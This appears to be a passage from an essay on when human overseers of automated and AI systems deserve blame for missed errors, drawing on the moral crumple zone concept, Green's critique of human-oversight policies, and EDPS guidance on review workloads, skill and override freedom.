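The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) discusses the principle behind this reaction, that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. A related principle, often associated with Kant, is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ignorance is a separate excuse. Someone who takes a colleague's lunch after reasonably mistaking it for their own does not deserve the blame a thief would.

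The ability to do otherwise comes in degrees. In the encyclopedia's example, a man hands his wallet to a mugger. He was physically able to refuse, but no reasonable person would have, so there seems to be no clear answer to whether he had a choice. An overseer who would lose their job for refusing to sign is in a similar but less extreme position.

Some philosophers reject the principle. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that being unable to do otherwise excuses people only if it explains why they acted as they did. Suppose a physician who has too many files to review properly watches films all afternoon and approves every file unopened. The workload doesn't explain why they opened none, so by Frankfurt's argument it doesn't excuse that. A defender of the principle can also blame the physician, who could have opened some of the files, so on either view an impossible workload excuses only the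 part of the job that was impossible.

### Too little time

Suppose an employer gives an overseer 300 items to review in an eight-hour day. Without any breaks, that leaves

8 × 60 × 60 / 300 = 96 seconds

for each. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the overseer can complete 48, and all 300 would take 50 hours. No amount of diligence changes this.

A diligent overseer might review 48 items properly and approve the other 252 with little scrutiny. At the error rate in the running example, 6 of the 300 items are wrong. If the overseer catches 70% of the errors in the items they review properly and 5% of those in the rest, they will catch about 0.9 of the 6 on average, or 15%. With ten minutes for every item, the same person would catch 4.2. A seeded-error test under the real workload would therefore make a careful overseer look much like a rubber-stamper.

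The overseer still chooses which files get the ten minutes. If they pick risky ones, such as those of patients on many drugs, and the 48 they choose contain half of the errors, their catch rate rises to about 38%. An employer can fairly judge them on that choice and on whether they reported leaving the other 252 unreviewed.

The employer could have done this arithmetic before setting the quota. Reviewing 300 items a day properly takes seven overseers. With fewer, the employer could check only a sample and say so. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions. They call review without the practical capacity for independent judgment "fictional human oversight". Their perspective article has no new data, but this recommendation hardly needs any when the quota is six times what one person can do.

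Most quotas are less clear-cut. Sixty items a day would leave eight minutes each, and a quick worker might manage that. People can also dispute the ten minutes, as they did with Utah's search warrants. The employer could settle this by timing good reviewers on files with planted errors to find out how fast they can work before they start missing the errors.

### Too little information

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes a common view that people are blameworthy only if they were aware of what they were doing, unless their ignorance was itself their fault. A physician who can see only the AI's summary isn't to blame for missing a side effect that the summary omits, but one who could open the full file with one click and never does is at fault for not knowing. If opening the file takes 15 minutes and a call to another department,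 the physician lacks information because they lack time.

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error.

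### Too little skill

An overseer with the whole file and plenty of time may still be unable to see the mistake. When police use facial recognition, software often proposes a match and a person makes the final decision. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgments of facial similarity with those of six commercial and open-source systems. Nearly 4,000 people also took a standard test of face recognition for the study, and their ability varied widely. Someone near the bottom of that range could compare two photographs for ten minutes, write down honest reasons and still approve a false match.

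CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports Dobolyi's advice that organisations should test how well each reviewer recognises faces, just as they would test the software. This seems right, but the study measured people's agreement with the algorithms, not whether they caught the algorithms' errors. The best face recognisers agreed with the algorithms most, so they may override a system less often than weak recognisers do, which is another reason to distrust override rates. They might also share some of the system's mistakes.

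Dobolyi's co-author Ahmed Abbasi goes further, suggesting in the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* that a large part of the population is "not that great at recognizing faces". He is judging people by the standard of the best AI, but the differences between people are reason enough to test reviewers.

Careful overseers are not to blame for lacking the skill the job requires, although a court may still find them negligent because the legal standard is objective. The employer is at fault if it never tested them. Physicians can study drug interactions, but it is less clear that training can turn a poor face recogniser into a good one, so selection may matter more than training for some jobs.

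In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that there are some monitoring jobs nobody can do. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is working. Bainbridge concludes, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". This is true of someone who has to follow a fast calculation in real time, but less true where checking is easier than doing the work, as when a lawyer looks up a case that an AI has cited.

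### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a person in this position absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation.

One example is the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

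The driver was not blameless. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show, and the driver could easily have watched the road instead. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, and the investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. The case is clearer evidence that the company escaped blame it deserved than that the driver was innocent.

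Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. It wrongly indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, whereas crumple zones tend to form straight after a dramatic accident. This is a single counterexample, but it gives employers a reason to finish investigating before they name anyone as responsible.

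Elish's cases illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is. The pattern also has experimental support. In the study of mock fault judgments described earlier, people who learned that an AI could not legally be at fault often shifted its share of the fault to the user or the victim.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. It argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies nevertheless make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a person is supposedly there to catch the errors. An agency can then adopt a system it would otherwise have had to fix or reject, and when the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person using it. One of Green's examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit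 after a false facial recognition match.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the agency's case before it could go ahead.

People can sometimes oversee algorithms. Airport screeners catch most projected weapons, and a physician with the right records can catch a wrong dose. But Green's second argument doesn't depend on people being unable to oversee algorithms, only on agencies rarely checking whether their own overseers can do the job. If an agency has never measured this, the overseer's presence is no reason to trust the system.

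### What organisations should provide

The EDPS is more hopeful than Green that better conditions can make oversight work. Its 2025 paper gives practical guidance and offers no legal interpretation. It recommends that organisations provide:

- stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours
- enough time for each review, depending on how much judgment it takes
- freedom to override the system without fear of open or unspoken consequences
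- training that covers the system's limits, examples of its failures and what to do about them
- investigations that look for causes throughout the system, so that the overseer does not become a scapegoat.

Wages and contracts can affect the quality of a review. The EDPS gives the example of content moderators employed by subcontractors, who must judge violent or abusive material within seconds, often without counselling. An exhausted moderator is less attentive, and a temporary contract makes it riskier to object.

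### Should a professional refuse to sign?

One can make a serious argument that none of this excuses a professional. Other people take a signature to mean that a qualified person has checked the work, so anyone who cannot check it should refuse to sign. Similarly, an American aviation regulation makes the pilot in command both "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation.

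Defenders of this view can accept that "ought" implies "can". The physician with 300 files could not review them all, but could have declined to sign 300 approvals. Philosophers also "trace" responsibility back to an earlier time, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains. A physician who accepts the quota knowing what it involves may therefore be responsible for errors they later had no time to catch.

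This argument works best for overseers who have the pilot's authority as well as the responsibility, and many lack that authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Where overrides were prohibited, an adviser could overrule the algorithm only by defying the manager.

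Pressure can also undermine oversight without a prohibition. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments, employees were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices. Targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. They had more power to object than the Polish advisers, so they probably deserve more blame, but the managers who set the targets deserve even more.

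Refusal also depends on knowing that you can't do the job. An overseer given 96 seconds for a ten-minute review can see that the time is too short. But a physician may not know that the AI's summary leaves things out, and a poor face recogniser may believe they are good at it. The duty to refuse is therefore stronger for overseers who lack time than for those who lack skill.

Overseers who cannot risk refusing outright often have safer options. They can tell the employer in writing that the quota is impossible, or mark which files they did not review. A physician with a licence and other job offers should probably go further and stop signing. One written warning may be as much as anyone can reasonably ask of a moderator on a temporary contract.

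### Dividing the evaluation

An employer investigating a missed error can ask what stopped the overseer from catching it, and who could have changed that.

| What happened | Who should answer for it |
| --- | --- |
| The overseer had ten minutes and the full file, and did not open it. | The overseer |
| The overseer had 96 seconds for a ten-minute review and had reported the problem. | The employer |
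| The overseer had 96 seconds, told nobody and signed as if the review were complete. | The employer for the workload, and the overseer for the signature if they could safely have spoken up |
| The warning was in the file, but the review screen hid it. | The designer, and the employer if it knew |
| The overseer read the warning and did not understand it. | The employer for selection and training, and the overseer if they had overstated their skills |

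Designers can make the right decision harder without preventing it. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, its nose was so high that the computer treated sensor readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Review software can have a similar but smaller effect if approving takes one click and rejecting takes a form and a supervisor's permission.

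The employer can test these explanations by changing one condition at a time. If overseers catch 15% of seeded errors at 300 items a day but 70% at 48, most of the shortfall comes from the workload. If they catch more after the designer moves the medication list to the front page, the old screen was part of the problem. If one overseer still does badly with ample time and a good screen while colleagues do well, the employer should look at that person's skill and effort. People may try harder during a trial, so the employer should compare groups who all know they are taking part.

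When responsibility is divided, the employer, the designer and the overseer can each blame the others. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend naming someone who is responsible for the safety of the whole system. That person needs the power to cut the quota or switch the AI off. Otherwise they will be another crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not prevent.
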